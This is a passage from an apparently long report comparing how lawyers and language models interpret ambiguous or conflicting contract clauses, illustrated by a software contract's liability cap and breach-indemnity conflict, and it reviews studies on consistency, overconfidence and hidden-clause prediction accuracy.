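Suppose the model takes both clauses into account and writes, "The Supplier covers data-breach losses up to one year's fees." This is correct only if clause 9 prevails, and competent lawyers could disagree about that. The summary presents one interpretation as part of the contract, so a reader may not realise that there is a question to settle.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) named this behaviour in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. Ambiguity collapse happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model gives only one. They use "ambiguity" to cover both words with separate meanings and words with fuzzy boundaries, such as "reasonable". One harm they describe is a loss of alternatives, in which the user never learns that other readings exist. Another is normative smuggling, in which the model's priorities replace the user's, although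 the answer looks neutral. The summary above gives a reading that favours the supplier.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models, like people, often have to choose one meaning of an ambiguous text to be useful, but they give three reasons to treat models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so a single tendency in how a model resolves ambiguity affects a huge number of answers. Users are more likely to take a model's confident prose as final, whereas they may treat a person's answer as something to discuss. And when an institution settles a meaning, its decision usually has an identifiable author and a procedure for challenging it.

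Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often models give only one reading of an ambiguous contract. The second reason is the weakest here. A small-business owner may well treat a lawyer's letter as final too, and can question a chatbot more cheaply and with less embarrassment. The loss of alternatives is more serious, because even a sceptical owner can't weigh a reading that nobody has mentioned.

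Many tests of contract reading would not show whether a model notices ambiguity. A common format asks whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, with no option for "unclear". One exception, which Chen and colleagues include in their evaluation, is a set of 138 questions about whether an insurance policy covers a claim. The possible answers include "It's ambiguous", which is correct when the lay readers who set the answer key disagreed strongly.

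Asking the model for alternative readings would probably work for clauses 9 and 14, since each plainly supports a different result, but it can also lead the model to report ambiguities that don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash found a discrepancy in almost every contract when asked whether there was one, and a model that offers a second reading of every clause is no more informative than one that never does. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues added a worked example to the instructions, the models missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms. A client could check for false alarms by also asking about a clause with an obvious meaning, such as the payment date, and seeing whether the model invents a dispute about it.

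The client needs to know whether the second reading is a serious possibility or just an argument someone could make, and even a good list of readings won't show that.

### Does it help to ask again?

Some clients will ask the same question again and trust the answer if it doesn't change. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such repeated answers are. They had nine language models and a specialised classification tool mark 17 statements about each of 123 contracts as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Overall accuracy ranged from 74% to 83%.

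The researchers then chose one statement from each of 30 contracts and asked the model about it twelve times. They varied only whether the model also saw the other statements, whether it had to answer them too, and in what order.

| Model | Correct answers overall | Statements right all 12 times | Statements with changing answers | Statements with the same wrong answer all 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
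| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 22 | 2 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same overall score, but Haiku changed its answers on almost twice as many statements. Changing the order of the requested answers altered 14 of Haiku's 90 responses, 12 of them for the worse. GPT-6 Astra changed its answers least of the four models, but it also repeated the same wrong answer most often, doing so on six statements. A client who asked it about one of those statements twelve times would have become more confident in the wrong answer with every reply.

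A second round tested three of the language models and the classification tool on the other 93 contracts. When a system gave the same answer all twelve times, that answer was wrong in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the system. Taking a majority vote of three answers tripled the cost without clearly improving accuracy, which changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points.

These were classification questions, so they don't measure how often a summary would change. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* re-examined nine of its own questions about contracts and found that the contract supported the answer key in only two. Six had an invalid key or too little source text to settle the answer, and one was borderline. But faulty keys don't make repetition more useful, because a model that has misread clause 14 may misread it the same way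 when asked again.

### Lawyers leave things out too

It would be unfair to compare a model's summary with a perfect one, because lawyers also decide what a client doesn't need to know, and they get tired partway through a long contract. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports what reviewers said about human and AI summaries of medical research. Their examples of human error included "inhalation of 100%", where the writer had left out the word "oxygen". They listed an "absence of errors and omissions" among the features of summaries they suspected AI had written. They also valued judgements that went beyond the published sources, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a firm conclusion.

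A lawyer's main advantage when writing a summary is knowing the client. A lawyer who knows that the software customer stores medical records will mention clause 14 even in a three-line email. A model can do the same if the customer tells it about the records, but the customer has to realise that they are relevant.

The customer can also keep questioning a model at almost no cost, while every call to outside counsel may be billed. Follow-up questions are a good way to find what a summary omitted, provided they differ from the first question. Asking "Are you sure?" is likely to produce the same answer again, so it is more useful to ask for quotations of the relevant clauses. Further questions can cover exceptions, definitions and terms a customer would normally expect but the contract lacks.

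An owner can write these questions once, or pay a lawyer to write them, and use them for every ordinary contract. They won't help much with an unusual term that nobody thought to ask about. If the supplier will hold all the company's data, someone should still read the whole document.

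## What makes a contract question a close call, and how reliably do lawyers answer one?

Anyone who reads the whole software contract will find both the cap in clause 9 and the promise in clause 14, but rereading them won't settle which prevails. This is a close call, a question on which competent lawyers could reasonably reach different answers. Most questions about a contract aren't close. For example, nobody needs a legal opinion to find the annual fee. Close calls usually come from an ambiguity, a vague standard, a contradiction or a gap.

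### Four sources of close calls

Wording is ambiguous when it reasonably supports more than one meaning. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, retell the best-known example, an English case from 1864. A contract said that cotton would be carried from Bombay to Liverpool on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships with that name made the voyage that year, one leaving in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell before the later ship arrived, and the buyer refused the cargo. The court sided with the buyer because the two companies had different deals in mind.

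That ambiguity is obvious once somebody mentions the other ship. Solan and colleagues worry more about ordinary words whose limits are unclear, because each reader may think the meaning is plain. US courts have split over whether "pollution" in an insurance policy includes fumes that never leave the building. In one Kansas case, a haulage company had delivered cattle feed containing metal fragments. The court held that the pollution exclusion in the company's policy clearly applied, but acknowledged that courts elsewhere read such exclusions more narrowly.

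Vague standards, such as "reasonable efforts", impose a duty without saying how much is enough. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, cites a 1916 New York case in which an employer had promised an employee "a fair share" of the profits. The court found the promise too indefinite to enforce. Modern US courts are often more willing to supply a reasonable figure, but lawyers can still disagree about what it should be. If the software contract required "reasonable security", a successful hack wouldn't prove that the supplier had broken its promise.

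The UK case *MT Højgaard v. E.ON* (2017) is an example of a contradiction. A contract for offshore wind turbines required the contractor to follow an international design standard and also called for foundations designed to last 20 years. The standard contained an error, and foundations that complied with it began to fail. The High Court held the contractor liable for about €26 million in repair costs, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court restored the High Court's decision. It treated the standard as a minimum and the 20-year life as a stricter promise that the contractor also had to keep.

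A gap is a situation for which the contract has no term. *Generative Gap Filling* mentions a 1990 Ohio case in which the price depended on a list that was no longer published, and the court filled the gap. A software contract that doesn't require the supplier to return the customer's data has a gap too.

### Accidents and deliberate silence

Many close calls are accidents. Clause 9 might come from the supplier's standard form and clause 14 from the customer's, and nobody checked how they fit together. Others arise because the parties sensibly left out an unlikely event, since, as Ben-Shahar notes, negotiating and drafting a term for every contingency can cost more than it is worth. One party may also keep quiet about something it knows, so the contract never deals with it.

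Ben-Shahar focused mainly on gaps that both parties leave on purpose because they can't agree. Negotiation manuals recommend settling the easy issues first, since a dispute over a hard one could end the negotiations. In a California case, a buyer agreed to pay $50,000 for 16 acres of a 450-acre property, and the parties put off deciding which 16 acres. When the seller backed out, the court let the buyer enforce the sale, but only for a parcel that the seller chose.

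The reason for a gap can affect how a court should fill it. Ben-Shahar imagines a landlord and tenant who settle everything except the rent, when similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month. If they left the rent out just to save time, the court should supply a typical figure, perhaps $4,000. If the landlord wrote the lease and could easily have included a figure, setting the rent at $3,000 would encourage landlords to be clearer. If the parties tried to agree on a rent and failed, Ben-Shahar would let either enforce the lease on the terms most favourable to the other, so a tenant who sued would pay $5,000 and a landlord who sued would receive $3,000. This last rule is a proposal, although he found courts that had done something similar. Courts usually refuse to fill a gap that the parties have expressly left for further agreement.

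Ben-Shahar was writing about missing terms, but parties could leave a contradiction in place for the same reason. Suppose the supplier refused to sign without a cap and the customer refused without full cover for breaches. Each got its clause, and neither mentioned the conflict. A lawyer who now proposes a sentence to resolve it will reopen an argument that could end the deal. That may still be good advice, but the client should know the risk, and no one can tell from the contract's text how the two clauses came to be there.

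### How courts choose between readings

Courts say they try to work out what the parties intended, and they start with the contract's words. According to Solan and colleagues, a US judge first decides whether the language has more than one reasonable interpretation. If there is only one, the judge enforces it and ignores evidence that contradicts it. If there is more than one, the judge can consider emails, earlier drafts and other evidence of what the parties meant.

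Courts differ in how much of this background they will look at before deciding that the words are clear, so the same clause in a client's contract may be clear in one court and ambiguous in another. Schwartz and Scott (2010), in *Contract Interpretation Redux*, object to courts that insist on the wider context, because this prevents businesses from choosing to rely on the text alone.

Several other rules help when the wording is unclear. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, gives specific terms more weight than general ones. Courts may also read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Some contracts have an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the contract's parts in case they conflict. The software contract has none, so the last row of this table assumes the parties added one.

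| Rule | Argument that the supplier owes $1 million | Argument that the supplier owes $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | "In full" leaves no room for a limit | "Total liability" leaves nothing out |
| Wider context | The supplier's sales team promised unlimited cover by email | The supplier lowered its price in return for the cap |
| Specific over general | Clause 14 deals only with data breaches | Clause 9 deals specifically with amounts |
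| Against the drafter | The supplier wrote the contract | The customer wrote the contract |
| Order of precedence | Clause 14 is in a data schedule that ranks above the main terms | Clause 14 is in a schedule that ranks below them |

Preferring the specific term probably helps the customer more, since data breaches are a narrower subject than liability in general. But the supplier can reasonably reply that a cap would limit very little if it gave way to every specific promise in the contract.

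Reading against the drafter is a powerful rule for insurance policies, which customers rarely get to negotiate. It carries less weight if both companies had lawyers and bargained over the wording. Bagchi's *A Charitable Reading of Grey Holes* quotes a Delaware court that generally looks to the "most reasonable meaning" in heavily negotiated contracts. An order-of-precedence clause often ranks whole documents, so it wouldn't resolve a conflict between clauses 9 and 14 if both were in the same document.

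What each company knew can also decide the case. Under the *Restatement*, if the supplier knew that the customer believed breach cover was unlimited, and the customer did not know that the supplier disagreed, the customer's meaning prevails. If neither knew what the other believed, a court could in theory find, as the *Peerless* court did, that there was no agreement. Solan and colleagues think this is a poor general solution because it always favours the party with the obligation, here the supplier.

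A lawyer can therefore apply the rules competently and still be unsure of the answer, because the rules do not set how much weight each one deserves.

### Readers expect too much agreement

A lawyer who advises on a close call has to predict how other people, especially a judge, will read the words. Solan and colleagues tested this skill in 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park. Each person read about one of two insurance disputes, based on questions that had divided the courts. Some decided whether "pollution" had caused the illness of workers who inhaled contaminated sand. Others decided whether "earth movement" had damaged a house shaken by nearby blasting. They then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

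People split almost evenly on both questions. On average, they overestimated how many others agreed with them by 19 percentage points on the pollution question and 24 on the earth movement question. The researchers then put the same disputes to 64 state and federal judges at a conference.

| Judges' answer | Judges who gave it | Agreement they expected from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 12% | 70% |
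| Pollution: no | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 27% | 77% |
| Earth movement: yes | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement: no | 71% | 73% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 6% | 79% |

The judges overestimated agreement by an average of 26 percentage points for pollution and 15 for earth movement. Most of the error came from judges in the minority, while those who answered "no" on earth movement estimated their colleagues' agreement almost exactly. Judges who gave the same answer expected roughly 70% to 80% agreement whether their group was large or tiny, so a judge's belief that most colleagues agreed was almost no evidence that they did.

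The study covered only two disputes, which the researchers chose because courts disagreed about them, and some of the groups in the table contain just a few judges. A much larger replication, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), supports the finding for the public. It had 1,380 participants and covered 25 insurance terms. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and participants had to decide whether this included a roof damaged by waves that the wind had driven into the house. On questions like this, which the researchers designed to be controversial, participants overestimated agreement by 15 points on average.

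Waldon and colleagues also wrote cases they believed fell outside the cover, and only 72% of participants agreed. They concluded that they had probably shown the same bias when designing the test. They didn't test any judges or specifically recruit lawyers, so the evidence on judges still comes from the original 64.

This pattern may be rational. Belitz, Engert and Michl argue in *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* that lawyers have limited knowledge of the standard a court will apply, so their own view of a case is reasonable evidence of what the court will decide. Their experiment with 215 law students largely confirmed that predictions follow the student's own view. If they are right, a client should get a better estimate by averaging the separate answers of several lawyers, because each has a different piece of the evidence, though this would cost too much to be worthwhile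 for a $5,000 order.

Trained readers also disagree on tasks that involve no prediction. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people with training in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied a particular legal article without citing it. They agreed on 67% of the items, which gives a score of 0.33 after correcting for chance agreement, where 1 is complete agreement. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) reports 26% agreement on whether a simplified legal sentence kept its legal meaning, although two of the five annotators regularly disagreed with the other three. Neither task is contract advice, but the second suggests that people can disagree about whether a plain-language summary is accurate.

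### How well lawyers predict results

Lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US litigators to choose a case they expected to go to trial, state the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimate the probability of achieving it. In the 481 cases whose outcomes the researchers later learned, the lawyers had predicted a 64% chance of success on average, and 57% of them succeeded.

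The average gap of seven points hides larger errors in both directions. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who were more than 75% sure gave an average estimate of 81% but succeeded only 63% of the time, so when a litigator tells a client "80%", the real chance is probably closer to 60%. Predictions between 46% and 65% were fairly accurate. The 65 contract cases followed the same general pattern, with lawyers too pessimistic when their estimates were low and too confident when they were high.

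Experience didn't make lawyers' predictions more accurate. Those with more than ten years in practice predicted a 63% success rate and achieved 55%, while those with less experience predicted 65% and achieved 57%. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail before making their estimate had no effect on average confidence. Lawyers may be overconfident partly because they don't always notice their failures. When the researchers asked afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, but only 57% had.

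Lawyers who review contracts probably have even less chance than litigators to learn from their mistakes. A litigator eventually gets a settlement or a verdict, but when a contract lawyer says clause 14 will prevail, the lawyer and client may never find out whether that was right. Judges can be overconfident too. According to *Optimistic Overconfidence*, nearly 90% of US magistrate judges believe that higher courts reverse their decisions less often than those of most of their peers.

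The litigators' success rate doesn't show how often lawyers get contract advice wrong, because the litigators were predicting the outcomes of whole cases, with witnesses, juries and opponents who might settle, and 59% of the cases did settle. They also chose their own goals, and the study lost many lawyers whose trials were postponed. *Generative Gap Filling* is a closer test of contract reading. Experienced lawyers identified 59% of the hidden terms, but they had to work out what the parties wrote, not what a court would decide.

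Taking a client's side may distort a lawyer's judgement further. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued or judged a real insider-trading case. The instructor assigned the roles effectively at random. Afterwards, half of the students who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

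The students had just argued the case aloud, which a lawyer reviewing an unsigned contract usually hasn't done, so the effect on contract advice may be smaller. Even so, as a precaution, the software customer could send both clauses to another lawyer and ask which one prevails without revealing which side it is on. If that lawyer prefers clause 9, the question may be closer than the customer's own lawyer made it seem.

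### What a lawyer can honestly offer

A lawyer can't honestly promise the software customer that clause 14 will prevail. A useful answer might look like this:

> The argument for clause 14 is stronger because that clause deals specifically with data breaches and the supplier wrote the contract. The chance that a court would agree is perhaps 50% to 70%. The supplier will argue that "total liability" includes liability under clause 14. I would ask for an exception in clause 9 before you sign.

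The range is deliberately wide because nothing in these studies supports a figure as precise as "63%". It is still more useful to the customer than "it could go either way". The answer also includes the facts behind the estimate, so the customer can correct them. For instance, if the customer's own lawyer drafted clause 14, one of the two reasons no longer applies.

The proposed change is more useful than the probability because it makes the contract clear enough that no estimate is needed. A real contract reproduced in *ACORD* (2025), a collection of clauses for testing search tools, avoids the doubt by opening its liability cap with the words "except for liability arising under Section 8 of this agreement". The customer could ask for the same exception for clause 14. If the supplier refuses, a separate cap of, say, $600,000 for data breaches would also settle the question, and so would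 a sentence confirming that clause 9 applies. That sentence would settle it against the customer, but the customer would know before signing that it needs insurance.

The two companies can agree more easily at this stage because neither knows whether there will be a breach. After a breach, every dollar the customer gains comes from the supplier.

But asking is also risky. If the supplier rejects the exception and the customer signs anyway, a court that considers the negotiations may treat the refusal as evidence that the cap applies. The customer would also find it harder to claim it didn't know the supplier read the contract differently. So before sending the redline, the lawyer should ask the customer what it will do if the supplier says no.

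## Can language models settle close calls of interpretation?

A lawyer who gives the software customer a 50% to 70% chance of winning on clause 14 is predicting how a judge will read the contract. Developers train language models to predict text, and asking one about a clause costs almost nothing. If the model's prediction were as good as the lawyer's, the customer would have less reason to pay for advice even on a close call.

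### Asking a model what the parties meant

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Arbel and Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. One of their examples is the insurance litigation after Hurricane Katrina, when levees failed and water covered much of New Orleans. Many policies excluded damage from a "flood", and policyholders argued that the word didn't cover a disaster caused by human negligence. A federal appeals court ruled against them after consulting sources including four dictionaries, an encyclopaedia and two treatises. Arbel and Hoffman instead used ten models that convert phrases into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases of related meaning. They measured how close the exclusion was to descriptions of various kinds of damage. Whether a flood had a natural cause made little difference to the measurements, and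 this supported the court's ruling.

Another example is a prenuptial agreement between Mark and Jennie Famiglio. Mark's payment to Jennie depended on how many full years they had been married when either filed "a" petition for divorce. Jennie filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. She would get $2.7 million based on the first filing and $4.2 million based on the second. A Florida appeals court chose the first, but GPT-4 favoured the second. So did an older model whose internal probabilities Arbel and Hoffman could inspect. At the point where its answer had to name a filing, it gave the word "second" a probability of about 95%.

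Nobody can check whether the court or the models understood the couple correctly. Arbel and Hoffman accepted that a sensible answer isn't necessarily a correct one. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein went further in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), arguing that no experiment could show a model's reading to be correct, because no independent record of a text's true legal meaning exists to compare it with. Not everyone accepts court decisions as a substitute. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky found that Claude decided 27 of 37 US Supreme Court cases the way the Court had, and wrote that he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Anyone who agrees with him can't use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

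Grimmelmann and colleagues also warn against trusting an answer just because it is well argued. A well-argued legal opinion used to be good evidence that somebody had worked through the problem, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A model can produce equally good prose without that work. If the software customer receives two elegant pages on why clause 14 prevails, the quality of the writing is no reason to believe the conclusion.

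### Hiding a clause to create a right answer

Arbel and Hoffman responded with the hidden-clause experiment they report in *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026). The hidden clause would have settled each question, so they could mark the answers.

The main test used three contracts from US court files, partly because models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The researchers invented a dispute over each contract and offered four possible answers. The participants were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six models also took the test, 20 times each, with the answers in random order.

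In one contract, a performer hired a booking agency, then slipped, was injured and had to cancel the show. The question was whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave it the full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker hired a law firm and then accepted a settlement without telling the firm. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage.

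Guessing would get 25% of answers right. The public scored 55%, the students slightly more, and the lawyers and judges 59%. The models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for the weakest to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also asked a follow-up question about the details of each hidden clause. About 26% of people answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% for the models.

The lawyers' lead over the public was too small to be statistically significant. The result comes from 48 lawyers and three contracts, so it is weak evidence about how well lawyers read contracts in general. The lawyers were answering an online survey about strangers' deals and had no client to question. But neither did the models, and their lead was large.

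### The extra bottles

The third contract was the only one where experience seems to have been a disadvantage. Milo's Tea, a drinks company, had agreed to buy all the bottles it needed of certain types from the manufacturer CKS. In the invented dispute, Milo's told CKS it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS made the bottles and stored them for several months, but Milo's then refused to take them.

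The hidden clause let CKS charge for stock it held because of a purchase order or a forecast, so Milo's had to pay. The lawyers did worse on this question than the students and the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought that only a signed purchase order would count, which was a sensible guess, and many supply contracts may well work that way.

The models found the right answer in 84 of 120 runs, about as often as the public did. In all 84 of those runs, they then got the follow-up question about the price wrong, while people did much better on it. The hidden clause let CKS charge either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. In 81 of the 84 runs, the model instead chose the price in the contract's first section, which was easy to find but didn't apply.

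The answer key for this contract is open to argument. One of the options marked wrong was that Milo's had to pay because CKS had held the bottles for a long time, yet the hidden clause did mention stock held for more than three months. Arbel and Hoffman call this option tempting, but explain why they think the forecast is the better reason. So they had to interpret the clause to mark the test, even though they had its full text.

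### How much the models learned from the contract

A model might do well because it has read the contract closely or because it knows what such contracts usually provide. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the test, giving the models only each contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell to 68%. The models did just as well as before on the bottles and the legal fee, but little better than chance on the performer's contract. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular contract.

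The researchers also rewrote each contract to favour the other side. The models' predictions moved in the right direction but not far enough, and accuracy was 60%.

The researchers tested the same six models on 119 other contracts to see whether the results depended on their choice of the first three. Companies had filed nearly all of these with the US financial regulator in 2025 and 2026. Accuracy was 87%, and no lower on contracts filed after the models' known training dates. The models did best on standard documents, such as promissory notes (98%), and worst on indemnification (61%), which is also the subject of clause 14 in the software contract.

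The models' success at recovering a hidden clause depended most on whether it matched the default term, which is the one that the law or market custom supplies when the parties have not chosen another. The models recovered 94% of the clauses that matched the default and 60% of those that departed from it. These figures imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses departed from the default. All of these figures are approximate because a model sorted the clauses into the two groups.

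In a final test, which dropped the multiple-choice format, the models read a neutral description of a dispute and decided which side should win, first without the contract and then with it. The description alone was enough for many of the 145 agreements, so the researchers looked separately at the hard disputes. For each model, these were the disputes that two other models mostly got wrong without the contract.

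| Test | Models' accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three contracts, as signed | 88% | 25% |
| The same disputes, with no contract | 68% | 25% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% | 25% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% | 25% |
| Those with a hidden clause that matched the default | 94% | 25% |
| Those with a hidden clause that departed from it | 60% | 25% |
| Hard yes-or-no disputes, with no contract | 26% | 50% |
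| Hard yes-or-no disputes, with the contract | 49% | 50% |

Arbel and Hoffman take the rise from 26% to 49% as evidence that the models extract real information from a contract. It is, but the description had pointed the models to the wrong winner in these disputes, and reading the contract only brought them up to the accuracy of a coin toss. The researchers selected the hard disputes after the fact and call the analysis exploratory, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, these disputes are probably closer than the promissory notes to the questions a client would take to a lawyer.

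Arbel and Hoffman also write that 60% on unusual terms is still higher than the score of every group of people they tested. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the lawyers' 59% came from the three original contracts, and no lawyers read the rewritten contracts or the other 119. In a fair test, lawyers might score well below 60% on unusual terms, or above it.

### From hidden clauses to real disputes

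High accuracy on hidden clauses matters to a client only if the terms people leave out resemble the terms they write down. Arbel and Hoffman argue that they do, because the parts of a deal depend on one another. For instance, the price reflects who bears which risks, so the written terms give clues to the terms the parties would have added.

But the researchers created these gaps by hiding clauses, which probably left extra clues, because the parties had written the rest of each contract with the hidden clause in place. The performer's contract was the only one of the three originals that the models needed to see. It stated elsewhere that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", which comes close to stating the answer. A real contract that had never dealt with the commission would be less likely to contain such a sentence.

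Real gaps could also be easier to predict than written terms, because people tend to write down what isn't obvious and leave out what is. Arbel and Hoffman mention this, but add that the gaps that reach court may involve events nobody foresaw or disagreements the parties never resolved. Companies tend to settle disputes when both can predict the result, so judges see a disproportionate number of unpredictable cases. A model that is right about 87% of ordinary clauses could do much worse on those cases.

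Arbel and Hoffman say their method can't help with deliberate gaps. If the two companies knowingly left clauses 9 and 14 in conflict, there was no agreement for the model to recover, though a model asked about the two clauses would probably give an answer anyway.

These experiments also never tested which of two visible clauses prevails. What the parties intended can differ from what a court would decide. A court might read clause 9 against the supplier because the supplier drafted it, even if both companies had privately expected the cap to apply.

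### Asking in different words

A prediction is also less useful if it depends on how the client phrases the question. Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the Famiglio example on a later version of the same company's model, because the original was no longer available. The later version gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second", but the result depended on how the sentence began. "First" was twice as likely in "the ___ filing", while "second" was five times as likely in "the date of the ___ filing". When they made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude 3 both chose option A more than 90% of the time, whichever date it stood for.

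Casual wording changed the answers too. In an insurance case, a US judge had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Grimmelmann and colleagues put two versions of the judge's questions to GPT-3.5 a thousand times each. The formal version, which began with "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?", produced 12% yeses and 8% noes, with the rest undecided. The informal version, which began with "whats landscaping mean?", produced 7% yeses and 42% noes. A small-business owner who words a question casually might easily get a different answer from the one a lawyer would get by asking formally.

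Other researchers have found the same weakness. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested two legal scenarios in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* and found that users can easily steer a model towards the reading they prefer. Jonathan Choi, who calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges", had a model reword five of Arbel and Hoffman's scenarios 2,000 times each. The models' answers varied considerably with the wording, the choice of model and the method used to extract them.

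In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, using 138 insurance scenarios for which earlier researchers had collected answers from the public. One asked whether a damaged satellite navigation device was a car "accessory". The team put each scenario to 15 models in nine ways, such as asking "yes or no", asking "no or yes", and asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. These small changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers matched the public's moderately well at best, and only for some models and wordings.

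Except for GPT-4, the test used only models that anyone can download, and newer models may be more consistent. The test also took ordinary people's reading of the words as its standard, which suits an insurance policy better than a contract that two companies' lawyers have negotiated.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman replied to Choi by reanalysing his figures to see how often the rewordings changed GPT-4.1's final verdict, as opposed to its confidence. In two of the five scenarios the verdict changed at most 3% of the time, and in a third between 2% and 9%. In the remaining two it changed between 28% and 52% of the time. All five scenarios came from hard-fought appeals, so they are more difficult than most questions a business will ask. These figures are uncertain because Choi measured confidence in two ways, and for one scenario the resulting estimates of how often the verdict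 changed differ by a factor of eight or more.

Arbel and Hoffman also compare the models with people. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the group's average, and the models' answers were 20 to 24 points away. These figures show that people disagree too, but they don't measure how often the same reader changes sides when somebody rewords the question.

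In the researchers' own experiments, the six newer models mostly agreed with one another, even when the answers were in random order. Wording still had some effect. In the yes-or-no test, the researchers asked whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time, and in the remaining cases the model's verdict depended on which party the question was about.

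### Following rules and explaining them

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested how a model decides a whole case by giving GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions had a sympathetic defendant and others an unsympathetic one, which should make no legal difference. The precedent favoured upholding the conviction in some versions and overturning it in others. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, as law students had done in another experiment. Among the judges, by contrast, changing the defendant moved the share who upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect.

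The appeal had nothing to do with contracts. Every version came with a precedent that pointed to an answer, so the appeal tested whether a model follows a rule, not what it does when rules conflict. Posner and Saran ask whether the model's strictness makes it a better judge or a worse one. For the software customer, that strictness could make the model a worse guide to what real judges will do. If a judge would sympathise with a small company whose supplier had been careless, a model that disregards sympathy would underestimate the customer's chances.

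The best evidence that models can discuss contract law well comes from teaching. In an experiment described in Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, 16 US law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after a contracts class. They answered the questions, then compared answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred a model's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They marked 3.5% of the models' answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. The researchers had matched the answers for length and structure, so longer answers don't explain the preference. According to ThePrint, one of the systems was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been surpassed.

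This is good news for an owner who wants to know what an indemnity is or why courts sometimes read a term against its drafter. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, said that two opposing legal arguments can both be good, and that the study tested whether a model's answers meet the standard lawyers use to judge each other's arguments. The answers met that standard, though none of the questions involved a client with money at stake. But a model could write an excellent argument for clause 14 and an equally good one for clause 9, and the professors' marks would not show which would win.

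### Disagreement as a reason to call a lawyer

If models are reliable on ordinary terms and poor on unusual ones, a client needs some way to tell which kind a term is. The client could ask several models and see whether they agree. On 89 of the 119 recent contracts, all six models gave the same answer, and they were right on 87. On the other 30, where at least one model differed, only 57% of the answers were right.

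A company could accept the models' unanimous answers and send the other questions to a lawyer. On these contracts, it would have sent a quarter of the questions, which accounted for 78 of the models' 90 wrong answers. General-purpose models cost 15 to 46 cents per contract in Onit's extraction test, so at that rate asking six of them would cost about $1 to $3 per contract.

Disagreement between models is a less reliable warning for the most unusual terms, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The similarity between two models' errors averaged 0.54, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and the hidden clause in each appeared to reverse a conventional term. One let a licence holder transfer its rights to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models gave the same wrong answer, so a client would have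 had no warning. Using two weaker models to spot difficult disputes in advance worked once and failed once, so a company probably can't save money by relying on cheaper models to flag them.

Agreement between models can also hide a close call. Suppose six models each estimate a 60% chance that clause 14 prevails. If the customer asks only for an answer, each will probably choose clause 14, making the vote six to none. All six would have picked the more likely result, but the customer would still face a 40% chance of losing $800,000. It is better to ask each model for a probability and the best argument on the other side. The probabilities need some scepticism, though. Arbel and Hoffman cite research from 2023 in which the confidence levels models stated were usually far too high, a fault also found in litigators.

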